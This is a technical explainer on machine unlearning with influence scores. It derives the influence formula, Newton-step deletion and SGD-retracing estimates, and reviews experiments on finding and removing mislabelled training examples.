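# Removing the effect of bad training examples from a trained model with influence scores

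## What it means to delete a training example from a trained model

Machine unlearning is any procedure that removes the effect of chosen training examples from a trained model with less computation than full retraining. Much of the demand for it comes from privacy law. European rules let people withdraw their data from online services, and Peste, Alistarh and Lampert (2021), in *SSSE*, considered it a realistic possibility that this right would extend to models already trained on the data. The same procedures can repair a model. A classifier trained on mislabelled photographs, or a language model fine-tuned on arithmetic problems with wrong answers, carries the effect of those errors in its weights, and correcting the data set afterwards doesn't change the weights. Retraining on the corrected data removes the effect, but it requires repeating the full training computation.

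An influence score estimates, with less computation than retraining, how a model's weights or loss would change if one training example were removed from the training set. It can help find harmful examples, and some versions also give the change to make to the weights to remove an example's effect.

### Training as a balance of gradients

Training a model means choosing its weights, the numbers it computes with, so that an average loss comes out small. Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights and $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example $i$, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the label. With $n$ examples, training looks for the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise

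$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ is the vector of slopes of the loss on example $i$ with respect to each weight. It points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so training takes small steps against the average gradient until that average reaches zero. The gradients of individual examples need not be zero at that point, because they only have to cancel. Removing an example whose gradient is not zero therefore changes the weights at which the average is zero.

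How far the weights shift when an example is deleted depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes the loss's curvature around the current weights. The flatter the loss is there, the farther the weights must move to bring the gradient on the remaining examples back to zero.

### What wrong labels do to a network

Label noise means wrong labels in the training data. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) describes several kinds by the probability that one class is mislabeled as another. Symmetric noise flips each label with a fixed probability and spreads the flips evenly over the wrong classes, so at a 20% rate with ten classes, each wrong class receives about 2.2% of a given class's examples. Asymmetric noise swaps similar-looking classes, such as trucks and cars, with a probability that depends on the class but not on the particular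 picture. With instance-dependent noise, the probability also depends on the picture, so a blurred or ambiguous photograph is more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one. In all these cases the true class is one of the model's classes, whereas in open-set noise the picture belongs to none of them and its label is arbitrary.

Large networks can fit wrong labels. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) traces this finding to Zhang and colleagues, who in 2017 trained networks to high or even perfect accuracy on data with partly shuffled labels. Such networks typically do poorly on test data with correct labels. Arpit and colleagues found in the same year that accuracy on correctly labelled data is better early in training and then gets worse as the network fits the wrong labels.

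*Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026) examines the gradients of three designs of image classifier during that later phase. While a network is memorising wrong labels, the gradients of its last layer spread into more directions. Much of this spread comes from the wrong labels, which push the weights in directions that clean examples hardly use. In the experiments with artificial noise, 69% to 96% of the 100 examples that contributed most to the spread at its peak had corrupted labels.

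When a network memorises wrong labels, the errors can spread to its predictions on new examples. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) shows this in an experiment with photographs sorted into animals and objects. In the training data, 30% of the cats were labelled as objects and everything else was labelled correctly, so only 3% of all labels were wrong. A network trained until it made no training errors then misclassified close to 30% of new cats. The best possible classifier would have called every cat an animal, since most cats in the training data had that label.

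This is not always true. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models that memorised noisy labels on reasoning tasks by reusing the mechanisms they had already learned for the general rule, and calls this memorisation benign. Where that holds, unlearning has little damage to repair.

### Finding, retraining and editing

Finding errors in a training set and removing their effect from a trained model are separate tasks, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other. In *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) distinguish "data cleaning", which means identifying mislabelled samples, from "data deletion", which means eliminating the influence of known samples from a model that has already trained on them.

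An inspector can check only so many labels, so finding the bad examples means using a score to decide which to check first. Self-influence, the estimated change in an example's own loss when that example is removed from the training set, tends to be high for wrong labels because nothing else in the data supports them. Validation influence, the estimated change in loss on held-out data after the same removal, should be negative for a wrong label, since removing it should lower that loss.

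Once there is a list of examples to remove, the simplest remedy is to delete them and retrain the model from scratch. If the list contains every corrupted example, this is called clean retraining. Influence estimates are not used to change the weights, so if a paper reports that accuracy rose after the highest-scoring examples were deleted and the model was retrained, the gain is evidence only about the list.

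A weight edit changes the trained model directly instead of retraining it. This requires a score that gives the influence on parameters, a vector with one entry for every weight. Several popular scores can't be used this way because they give only a single number per example. Tan and colleagues include among these TracIn, which multiplies gradients together at saved stages of training and adds up the results.

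Some errors in the scores also matter for an edit but not for a ranking. If every score were half its true size, the examples would still be in the right order for inspection, but an edit based on the same estimates would move the weights only half as far as it should.

### The influence formula

Statisticians developed the tools behind influence scores to measure how much single observations affect a fitted regression, mainly in papers by Cook and others from 1977 onwards. Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife (1972) was a forerunner. Koh and Liang adapted these tools to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

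The exact answer to the question comes from leave-one-out retraining: drop the example, train again, and compare. Doing that for every example is hopeless, so the derivation replaces removal with something gentler. Give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $L(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell_z(\theta)$, and call the new optimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$. The gradient is zero at an optimum, so

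$$\nabla L(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell_z(\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, which means that both sides can be differentiated with respect to $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0$ the first term becomes the Hessian times the speed at which the optimum moves, and the second becomes the gradient of $z$:

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell_z(\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z(\hat\theta).$$

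Example $z$ already has weight $1/n$ in the average, and $\epsilon=-1/n$ cancels it exactly. Multiplying the speed by that amount gives the influence formula:

$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z(\hat\theta).$$

The last step is an approximation because it assumes that the optimum keeps moving in a straight line, at its speed at $\epsilon=0$, all the way to $\epsilon=-1/n$. The derivation also assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and a model that has reached its minimum, conditions that deep networks rarely meet.

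By the chain rule, the estimated change in a loss is the estimated weight change multiplied by the gradient of that loss. For self-influence, this gives $\frac{1}{n}\nabla\ell_z^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z$, which cannot be negative. It is large when the example has a large gradient, and also when that gradient points in a direction where the training loss is flat, because the other examples do little to constrain the weights in that direction. The gradients that Bathula and Joshi measured suggest that mislabeled examples often meet both conditions.

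### Deleting a group with a Newton step

Corrupted data rarely consist of one example. Let $S$ be a forget set, the examples whose effect is to go, with $k$ members, and call the remaining $n-k$ examples the retain set. The target is now the minimum of the average loss on the retain set. Peste and colleagues approximate the gradient of that loss by a straight line around the current weights $\hat\theta$ and solve for the point where the line crosses zero. This is one step of Newton's method, a standard procedure for finding a minimum. At $\hat\theta$ all $n$ gradients cancel, so the summed gradient of the retain set is exactly minus that of the forget set, and the step needs only the gradients of the deleted examples:

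$$\hat\theta_{-S}\;\approx\;\hat\theta+\frac{1}{n-k}\,H_{-S}^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

Here $H_{-S}$ is the Hessian of the average loss on the retain set. Summing the influence formula over the same group gives the same expression, except that $n$ replaces $n-k$ and the Hessian over all the data replaces $H_{-S}$.

Suppose the training values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and the model is a single number $\theta$ with loss $\frac12(\theta-x)^2$ on the value $x$. The average loss is smallest at the mean, so training gives $\hat\theta=6$. The gradient of each loss is $\theta-x$, so at $\hat\theta$ the five gradients are 5, 4, 3, 2 and $-14$. They sum to zero because $\hat\theta$ minimizes the average loss. The second derivative of each loss is 1 everywhere, so every Hessian in this example equals 1.

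If 20 is a typing error and we delete it, retraining gives the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is 2.5. The influence formula changes the fitted value by $\frac15\times(-14)=-2.8$, to 3.2. The Newton step changes it by $\frac14\times(-14)=-3.5$, to 2.5. The Newton step is exact here because the loss is quadratic, so its gradient is linear and one step reaches the minimum.

The influence formula gave 2.8 of the 3.5 units of movement needed, or 80%, when 20% of the data was deleted. The fraction of the movement it misses equals the fraction of data deleted whenever the deleted and remaining examples have the same average curvature. The average Hessians before and after deletion are then equal, and the influence formula differs from the Newton step only because it divides by $n$ instead of $n-k$. Its move is therefore $(n-k)/n=1-r$ of the Newton move, where $r$ is the fraction deleted. If both 4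 and 20 are deleted, the right answer is 2, a move of 4 units, but the influence formula moves 2.4 units, or 60%, and gives 3.6. Under the same curvature condition, if half the labels in a data set were wrong, an edit that added up influence estimates would go half the distance, even with an exact Hessian and a complete and correct list of the errors.

Conventions differ between papers, which matters when comparing them. The update that Peste and colleagues call the influence function update keeps the division by $n-k$ and changes only the Hessian, so it has no shortfall when the curvature is equal. Other papers sum the losses instead of averaging them, so no factors of $n$ appear, but the shortfall remains inside the Hessian. In the five-number example, the summed Hessian is 5 before the deletion and 4 after it, which gives the same two answers, $-14/5$ and $-14/4$.

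With one weight, the influence formula underestimates the effect of deleting examples by exactly their share of the total curvature. With many weights, that share can be large in particular directions even when the group is small. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) tested the formula on logistic regression, a simple convex classifier, with image, email and sound data. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples at a time, refitted the model, and compared the result with the estimates. The formula typically underestimated the effect, and the problem grew as the number of features approached or passed the number of examples. It also underestimated the effect of removing a single photograph of a car, mislabelled as a truck, that they had added to the training data.

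One correction divides each example's influence by $1-h$, where $h$ is the share of the curvature in the example's own direction that the example itself supplies. For the value 20 among five numbers, $h$ is $\frac15$, and $2.8/0.8$ gives the actual change in the mean, 3.5. Because the correction treats each example separately, it misses the joint effect of removing a group. When 4 and 20 are both removed, it predicts a mean of 3.0, which is closer to the true mean of 2 than the uncorrected estimate of 3.6.

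In a second paper, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) worked out how the errors grow for logistic regression with random features. When the number of deleted examples $k$ is much smaller than the number of features $d$, the influence formula's average error is about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times the Newton step's, ignoring logarithmic terms.

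The usual argument for the influence formula is that it takes less computation, since one inverse Hessian works for every possible group, whereas the Newton step needs a new one each time. This is a strong argument when searching through many groups, but a weaker one when deleting a single list of known errors once. The influence formula still needs one inverse. With $n$ training examples and $p$ weights, forming and inverting the Hessian directly takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations, as Koh and Liang point out. This is infeasible for a network with millions of weights, so every practical method has to approximate the inverse.

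### Why gradient ascent is a different step

Gradient ascent, one of the simplest and most common unlearning methods, tries to undo training by running it backwards on the bad examples. Training lowered their loss by stepping against their gradient, so gradient ascent steps along the gradient to raise the loss again. The sign of this step is right, since both formulas above contain the gradient of the deleted data with a plus sign. In the five-number example, the gradient at 20 is $-14$, and the fitted value does need to fall.

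The difference is the inverse Hessian. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, write the move that retraining makes, to first order, as

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,H_R^{-1}\,\nabla L_F(\hat\theta),$$

where $\rho$ is the deleted fraction, $H_R$ the Hessian of the retained data and $\nabla L_F$ the average gradient of the deleted data. This is the Newton step in other notation. Take a model with two weights, where the loss on the retained data has curvature 10 along one and 0.1 along the other, and suppose the deleted data pull equally on both. Retraining moves the second weight a hundred times as far as the first, because the retained data hold the first one firmly in place. Gradient ascent moves both by the same amount. No choice of step size turns one move into the other.

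Ascent also has no built-in stopping point. In the five-number example, suppose ascent on the value 20 starts at 6 with a step size of 0.25. The first step happens to land on 2.5, the right answer. The gradient is larger there, so the second step goes to about $-1.9$, which is farther from 2.5 than the starting point was, and each later step is longer still. Clean retraining raises the loss on the bad value from 98 to about 153, but nothing in the ascent procedure identifies 153 as the loss at which to stop.

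The usual fix is to descend on the retained data at the same time. The procedure then settles, but at the wrong point. With half weight on the ascent, the example settles at 0 instead of 2.5. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) derives the size of this error for linear regression. The Newton step has no error, pure ascent generally has some, and the combined method's error grows with the retrained model's own error on the deleted labels. This is a problem for repair work because a cleanly retrained model should have a large error on wrong labels, so the combined method's error will tend to be largest where the labels are worst.

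Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, found similar problems in practice. They ran ascent, with and without descent on the retained data, on a small image network and compared its predictions with those of 100 retrained networks. Most runs either stayed close to the starting model or damaged it badly. The few that worked depended on the choice of learning rate and stopping time, which would be hard to get right without the retrained networks for comparison. The researchers also analysed a form of logistic regression in which the deleted and retained examples are correlated, and showed that ascent combined with descent can settle on the opposite side of the original model from the retrained one, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged.

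### The share of the gap recovered

Clean retraining is the natural standard for a repair, but the gap between them in accuracy points can mislead when the bad examples did little damage. On Food-101N, a set of about 310,000 food photographs with an estimated 20% of labels wrong, Santana and Cordeiro measured 71.30% test accuracy for a network trained on everything and 74.19% after clean retraining. The best repair reached 73.10%, which is 1.09 points below clean retraining, but it recovered only 1.80 of the 2.89 points lost to the wrong labels.

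The share of the gap recovered puts those two numbers together. It is the accuracy gained by the repair divided by the accuracy gained by clean retraining:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{accuracy after repair}-\text{accuracy before}}{\text{accuracy after clean retraining}-\text{accuracy before}}.$$

An unrepaired model scores 0, a repair as good as clean retraining scores 1, and a negative share means that the repair made the model worse. The best repair on Food-101N scores 0.62, ending 1.09 points short of clean retraining. A repair that ended equally short on a data set where noise had done 20 points of damage would score about 0.95. The share is useful because noise rates, data sets and the damage available to repair vary widely between experiments.

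The measure covers only test accuracy. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and found that unlearning methods with the same loss on the deleted data, or with similar weights, could still produce very different outputs. Two repairs with the same share may therefore behave differently on particular inputs. The share is also unstable when the noise did little harm, because the denominator is then small and ordinary variation between training runs can change the result greatly.

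The measure fails under open-set noise, where some training images belong to none of the classes. Santana and Cordeiro replaced 30% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with arbitrarily labelled pictures from outside those classes. The network trained on all the data scored 95.11%, and clean retraining scored 93.77%. With a further 30% of ordinary wrong labels mixed in, the figures were 89.34% and 75.64%. Their explanation is that the outside pictures still help the network learn useful visual features, while clean retraining has far fewer images. Because clean retraining scores lower, the measure's denominator is negative, and a repair that moved the model closer to clean retraining would make it worse.

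## Finding mislabelled emails in a spam filter

Koh and Liang's 2017 paper, which brought the influence formula to machine learning, also contains the first well-known test of the formula on wrong labels. They chose a spam filter because such filters learn from labels that users supply, which can be careless or deliberately false. They split the Enron1 email collection into 4,147 training emails and 1,035 test emails. Their filter was a logistic regression on word counts, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in an email to estimate the probability that it is spam. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training emails, about 415, before training the filter.

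The experiment then simulated an inspector who checks part of the training set and corrects any flipped label. The inspector checked the emails in order of self-influence, in order of training loss, or at random. None of these orders used the test emails.

Koh and Liang published the results as plots, without a table of values. One plot shows the fraction of flipped emails found as the inspector checks more of the training set, and the other shows test accuracy. Inspecting emails in order of self-influence worked better than the other two orders and repaired the data set without much checking. The detection curves hardly varied across 40 random choices of which labels to flip. For comparison, an inspector who checks 20% of the emails at random will find about 20% of the errors, while a perfect order would find all of them in the first 10%.

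The accuracy gain came from correcting labels and retraining. The influence scores served only to choose which emails to check, and nobody edited the first filter's weights. Correcting a label also keeps the email in the training set, so a perfect inspector would end up with 4,147 correctly labelled emails. Clean retraining, which leaves out the mislabelled emails, would use only about 3,732.

### Why a wrong label scores high

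For logistic regression, self-influence splits into two factors. Let $x$ be the email's word counts and $s$ the probability that the trained filter gives to the opposite of the email's label. Putting the gradient of the logistic loss into the formula for self-influence gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\,s^2\,x^\top H^{-1}x.$$

The factor $s^2$ is large when the filter's prediction differs from the label. An email with a flipped label usually resembles correctly labelled emails, which move the filter's prediction towards the correct label and keep $s^2$ large. The factor $x^\top H^{-1}x$ is large when the email contains words that few other emails use, because the loss is flat along the weights of those words.

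The training loss is $-\log(1-s)$, so ranking by loss uses only $s$. This can rank a mislabelled email too low if it contains rare words, because the filter can fit the wrong label by adjusting the weights of those words. Suppose such an email has $s=0.3$ and $x^\top H^{-1}x=40$, while an ordinary, correctly labelled email has $s=0.5$ and $x^\top H^{-1}x=5$. Their losses are 0.36 and 0.69, so ranking by loss puts the correctly labelled email first. Leaving out the common factor $1/n$, their self-influences are 3.6 and 1.25, which puts the mislabelled email first.

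*Influence Sketching* (2016) gives some evidence that influence also picks out doubtful labels that nobody flipped on purpose. It reports that in a large regression, highly trusted labels made up 31% of the examples with ordinary influence but only 5% of those with very high influence. Influence also separated trusted from untrusted labels better than the residual, the gap between prediction and label. This evidence is indirect because an untrusted label is not always wrong.

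### Rare emails and repeated errors

A correctly labelled email can also have high self-influence if its words are unusual enough. Koh and Liang show the effect of rarity in another experiment, in which they trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital, after removing all but four of the children under ten. When the model misclassified a child in the test set, each of those four children had many times as much influence on the error as the next most influential patient, although their records were correct. These scores measured influence on another patient's loss, but an example with few others like it tends to have high self-influence for the same reason. Someone checking high-scoring examples by hand loses only a little time on a correct one, whereas deleting them all automatically would discard what little data there is on a rare group.

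Repeated errors cause the opposite problem, because they can make one another harder to find. Suppose 100 training emails from one mailing list contain exactly the same words, and the filter is free to fit them. It will give each a probability of being spam equal to the share labelled spam. The factor $x^\top H^{-1}x$ is the same for all 100, so their order depends only on $s$. If 30 labels are wrong, $s$ is 0.7 for the wrong ones and 0.3 for the correct ones, so the wrong ones rank first. If 60 are wrong, the values are 0.4 and 0.6, so the correct ones rank first. If all 100 are wrong, the filter fits them perfectly and every score is close to zero. Ranking by loss fails in the same way.

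Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) raised a related objection to leave-one-out scores in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, which introduced TracIn. Deleting one of several copies of a training example probably changes nothing, even if the copies together have a large effect.

Random flips largely avoid this problem because, as *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains, mislabelled examples picked at random differ from one another as well as from the clean data. Real errors can be more systematic, for instance when annotators confuse one class with another. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, tested errors of this kind on the 4s and 9s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They relabelled 20% of the 9s, about 1,190 images, as 4s. Instead of self-influence, they used each training image's average influence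 on the loss of misclassified test images, which requires trustworthy test labels. One threshold caught almost 90% of the relabelled images and only 0.40% of the others, so about 96% of the images it flagged were errors. On chest X-rays with 20% of the positive labels for one condition flipped, the wrong labels again tended to score higher, but the separation was weaker. The digit test did not cover groups where most labels are wrong, since correctly labelled 9s still outnumbered mislabelled ones by four to one.

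### Solving for the inverse Hessian

Each score contains the inverse Hessian multiplied by a gradient. Koh and Liang compute that product without forming the Hessian, which would have $10^{12}$ entries for a model with a million weights. They use products $Hv$ of the Hessian with a vector $v$ instead. Each has only a million entries and describes how the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction $v$. Differentiating the number $\nabla L\cdot v$ gives $Hv$ in about the time it takes to compute a gradient.

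An iterative solver can then find $t=H^{-1}v$ using only Hessian-vector products. This $t$ minimizes $\frac12 t^\top Ht-v^\top t$, since the gradient of that expression is $Ht-v$, which is zero when $Ht=v$. The method of conjugate gradients searches for this minimum using one Hessian-vector product per step. In exact arithmetic it can need as many steps as there are weights, but far fewer usually give a good approximation.

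Each of those steps passes over the whole training set. For large data sets, Koh and Liang use a faster method that starts from $r_0=v$ and repeats

$$r_j=v+(I-H)\,r_{j-1},$$

replacing $H$ at each step with the Hessian of one randomly chosen example. If $r$ stops changing, then $Hr=v$, which is the equation to be solved. The method requires curvatures no greater than 1, which rescaling the loss can ensure. With one weight, a curvature of 0.5 and $v=1$, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches the right answer, 2. With a curvature of 0.01 the right answer is 100, and after 100 steps the sequence has covered only about 64% of it. Flat directions are therefore the slowest to converge, and they are also the directions in which deleting an example moves the weights farthest. On a digit classifier with 7,840 weights and 55,000 training images, ten runs of 5,000 steps each gave accurate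 estimates.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes an alternative called EK-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature matrix by combining two much smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it replaces a matrix of $10^{12}$ entries with two of $10^6$ entries each, small enough for a computer to handle directly.

Validation influence needs only one solve, which multiplies the inverse Hessian by the validation gradient to give a vector that can be compared with each training gradient. Self-influence uses a different vector for each example, so an iterative solver would have to run 4,147 times for the spam data. For a model with few weights, inverting the Hessian once avoids these repeated solves. A weight edit needs only one solve, applied to the summed gradient of the forget set.

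### Self-influence in neural networks

The advantage Koh and Liang found for influence functions on a convex model did not carry over reliably to deep networks. Pruthi and colleagues tested a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10. They changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class with the highest probability under a model trained on correct data, which lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. Computing the full Hessian would have taken too long, so they applied influence functions to the last layer only. In the first 20% of the self-influence ranking, influence functions found less than half of the wrong labels, while TracIn, also applied to the last layer, found more than 80%. Correcting the labels TracIn found also improved accuracy more.

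The gap between influence functions and newer methods varies widely between experiments. On MNIST with 20% of labels wrong, *f-INE* (2025) reports that its method found mislabelled digits about as well as TracIn and only 3.83% better than influence functions on average. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) reports a much larger gap. Its method found over 80% of the wrong labels in the first 300 examples checked, whereas influence functions had to check 75% of the training set to find as many. Tan and colleagues later ran detection tests on larger image sets and on arithmetic problems for language models.

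### CHEF and a budget of 100 labels

*CHEF* (Wu, Weimer and Davidson, 2021) deals with labels that are uncertain rather than simply wrong. Automatic rules can label data with little human effort, but they give only probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a tweet is positive. The researchers could clean 100 labels. For every example and every possible label, they estimated how the loss on a small validation set would change if that label replaced the probabilities and the example then received full weight in training. They used the largest predicted improvement to choose both the example to clean and a label to suggest for it.

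They tested this on six data sets of about 12,000 to 78,000 training examples, using logistic regression on features from pretrained networks. The version that accepted the suggested labels without human annotators had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on almost every data set. On a set of tweets about airlines, it raised F1 from 0.6485 to 0.6697. The gains on the other five were between 0.001 and 0.006, and on three of those the gain was smaller than the reported spread between runs. Small gains are unsurprising, since 100 labels were less than 1% of each data set. Choosing examples by ordinary validation influence raised F1 by at most 0.0033 and lowered it slightly on two data sets. The improvement therefore depended on scoring the new label as well as the removal of the old one.

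To avoid full retraining after each batch of corrections, the work also used a procedure called DeltaGrad-L, which replays the original training steps and uses stored weights and gradients to approximate most of the computation. This was up to 7.5 times faster than retraining. Wu, Weimer and Davidson describe the resulting models as almost equivalent to the retrained ones, and on five data sets the F1 scores were within 0.003 of each other. On the airline tweets, however, the replayed model scored 0.6597 and the retrained one 0.6697, so replaying lost about half of the gain from cleaning.

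### Influential Rank and continued training

*Influential Rank* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs no human inspector. It starts with a network already trained on noisy labels and uses the last layer to compute two scores for each training image. The first is how far the layer's weights would move if the image were removed. The second is how much the image's influence varies between clean validation images of the same class. The reasoning is that a wrong label bends the boundary between classes, which improves predictions for some nearby images and worsens them for others. The method deletes images that score high on both measures and continues training on the rest, usually for two rounds of 20 epochs (passes through the data). It needs some clean images, 500 in the CIFAR experiments.

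The table gives the results for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. Park and colleagues measured 94.2% accuracy for a network trained on the original labels in the same configuration, so the last column uses that figure as the ceiling in place of clean retraining.

| Labels wrong at the start | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Labels still wrong after two rounds | Share of the gap recovered |
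|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.46% | 91.08% | 8.83% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 48.84% | 84.19% | 37.01% | 0.78 |
| 70% | 28.42% | 70.59% | 62.71% | 0.64 |

Accuracy rose by 42 points in the last row although most of the remaining labels were still wrong, so deleting errors can't be the whole explanation. The procedure also raises the learning rate at the start of each round, and at the end it relabels the deleted images with the network's own predictions, keeps the confident ones and trains again. As a control, Park and colleagues chose the deletions by high loss instead of influence and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. Accuracy at 70% noise rose from 29.91% to 53.43%, compared with 75.98% when they used influence scores, so about half of the improvement didn't depend on influence scores. Extra training with no deletions added only about one point.

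The gains were much smaller for networks trained with methods designed to resist noise. The accuracy of DivideMix, one of the best of these, rose from 91.27% to 92.42% at 70% noise. On CIFAR-10 with no added noise, the influence-score method deleted 1,011 images and accuracy rose from 94.2% to 96.6%, so at least part of its benefit does not depend on wrong labels.

### The 2025 test and an edit for wrong labels

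Zhu and Cangelosi applied Koh and Liang's original design to neural networks. They changed 10% of the training labels at random, retrained, ranked the examples by self-influence and plotted how many errors appeared in the first 10% to 50% of the list. They also ranked the MNIST images with their original labels, and judged 16 of the 20 with the highest self-influence to be mislabelled or ambiguous, including 3s that looked more like 8s.

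The test stopped at finding the errors, but Zhu and Cangelosi proposed two weight edits as future work. One sums the influence formula over the examples to be deleted. The other corrects their labels instead, by removing the effect of the old label and adding that of the new one. If $\tilde z$ is example $z$ with its corrected label, the edit should be

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}\approx\hat\theta+\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\sum_{z\in S}\bigl(\nabla\ell_z(\hat\theta)-\nabla\ell_{\tilde z}(\hat\theta)\bigr).$$

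Zhu and Cangelosi print the two gradients in the opposite order, which would move the weights the wrong way. In the five-number example, correcting 20 to 5 changes the mean from 6 to 3. The old and new gradients are $-14$ and 1, so the edit above changes the fitted value by $\frac15(-14-1)=-3$, which gives the correct mean of 3. The printed order would move it to 9.

Correcting labels also avoids the shortfall that affects deletion, because the number of examples stays the same. In logistic regression, the Hessian at the current weights does not depend on the labels, so the influence formula gives the full Newton step however many labels were wrong. Koh and Liang's spam filter is a logistic regression, so after the inspector had corrected the labels, one solve with the Hessian could have replaced the retraining. The only error would have come from the change in the loss's curvature between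 the old and new weights.

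## Removing harmful images by retracing the steps of training

The influence formula estimates how far the minimum of the loss moves when an example is removed. Neural networks rarely reach a minimum, and practitioners often stop training early, when the error on held-out data is lowest. In *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) therefore defined an example's influence as the change in the model's final parameters if the same training run had skipped that example.

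### The run that skips one example

Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Step $t$ takes a small batch $B_t$ of $b$ examples and moves the weights against their average gradient, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t).$$

The counterfactual run starts from the same initial weights and uses the same batches in the same order. Whenever example $z$ comes up, the run leaves $\nabla\ell_z$ out of the sum but still divides by $b$. Let $\theta'_t$ be its weights at step $t$, and let $d_t=\theta'_t-\theta_t$ be the difference between the two runs' weights. Hara and colleagues define the influence of $z$ as $d_t$, which exists at every step, whether or not training has converged.

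To estimate it, consider a step whose batch does not contain $z$. Both runs then use the same examples, but they evaluate the gradients at slightly different weights. If the weights are close, the two average gradients differ by about $H_td_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the average loss on that batch. Subtracting one update from the other gives

$$d_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta_tH_t)\,d_t.$$

If the batch does contain $z$, the counterfactual run also misses one push, which adds $\frac{\eta_t}{b}\nabla\ell_z(\theta_t)$ to the right-hand side. The difference is zero until $z$ first appears. Following every push to the end of training, at step $T$, gives the estimate

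$$\hat d_T=\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\frac{\eta_t}{b}\nabla\ell_z(\theta_t).$$

Later training steps shrink the change an image made to the parameters in directions where the loss curves upwards, provided the learning rate is small enough, and enlarge it in directions where the loss curves downwards. The estimate doesn't require an inverse Hessian or a convex loss.

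A model trained on the five numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 starts at 0, with all five numbers in every batch and a learning rate of 0.5. The ordinary run goes 0, 3, 4.5, 5.25 and on towards 6. The run that skips 20 goes 0, 1, 1.6, 1.96 and on towards 2.5, so the true difference after three steps is about $-3.3$. At each step, the recursion halves the previous difference and adds a tenth of the gradient of 20, which is $-20$, then $-17$, then $-15.5$. Its estimates are $-2$, $-2.7$ and $-2.9$, so it gets the sign and rough size of the difference right.

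If training continues, the gradient for the example 20 settles at $-14$ and the recursion settles at $d=-2.8$, the solution of $d=0.5d-1.4$. The estimated fitted value is then 3.2, the same as from the influence formula. In general, for a strictly convex loss and full batches, the repeated pushes form a geometric series with sum $\frac1nH^{-1}\nabla\ell_z$.

The right answer is still 2.5. The recursion moves the answer too little because it measures the gradient of 20 along the ordinary run, where that gradient ends at $-14$. The counterfactual run ends at 2.5, where the gradient is $-17.5$, and a fifth of $-17.5$ is the full move of $-3.5$. Retracing the run therefore removes the assumption that training reached a minimum, but the estimated move is still too small.

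### Walking back through the stored steps

The estimate has one entry for every weight, so computing it forwards through training for 50,000 images would mean keeping track of 50,000 vectors the size of the model. Hara and colleagues avoid this by choosing in advance to measure only the effect on validation loss. Let $u$ be the gradient of the average validation loss at the final weights. The product $u^\top\hat d_T$ then estimates the validation influence of $z$. Because the matrices $I-\eta_tH_t$ are symmetric, they can multiply $u$ instead of the gradient of $z$, so a single vector, updated backwards through training, is enough for all the images.

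The method has two phases. During training, the first algorithm stores the weights, the learning rate and the list of images in the batch at every step. The second algorithm starts with all scores at zero and goes from the last step to the first. At each step it does two things:

1. For every image $j$ in that step's batch, it adds $\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,u^\top\nabla\ell_j(\theta_t)$ to the image's score.
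2. It replaces $u$ with $u-\eta_tH_tu$.

Retracing the three steps of the five-number run starts with $u=1$. The last step adds $0.1\times(-15.5)=-1.55$ to the score of the number 20, and $u$ drops to 0.5. The middle step adds $-0.85$, $u$ drops to 0.25, and the first step adds $-0.5$. The total is $-2.9$, the same as in the forward calculation. When $u$ starts as a validation gradient, the most negative scores mark the most harmful images.

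Each backward step needs one Hessian-vector product on one batch. The running time is proportional to the number of steps, the batch size and the time for one gradient, so it grows in the same way as training time.

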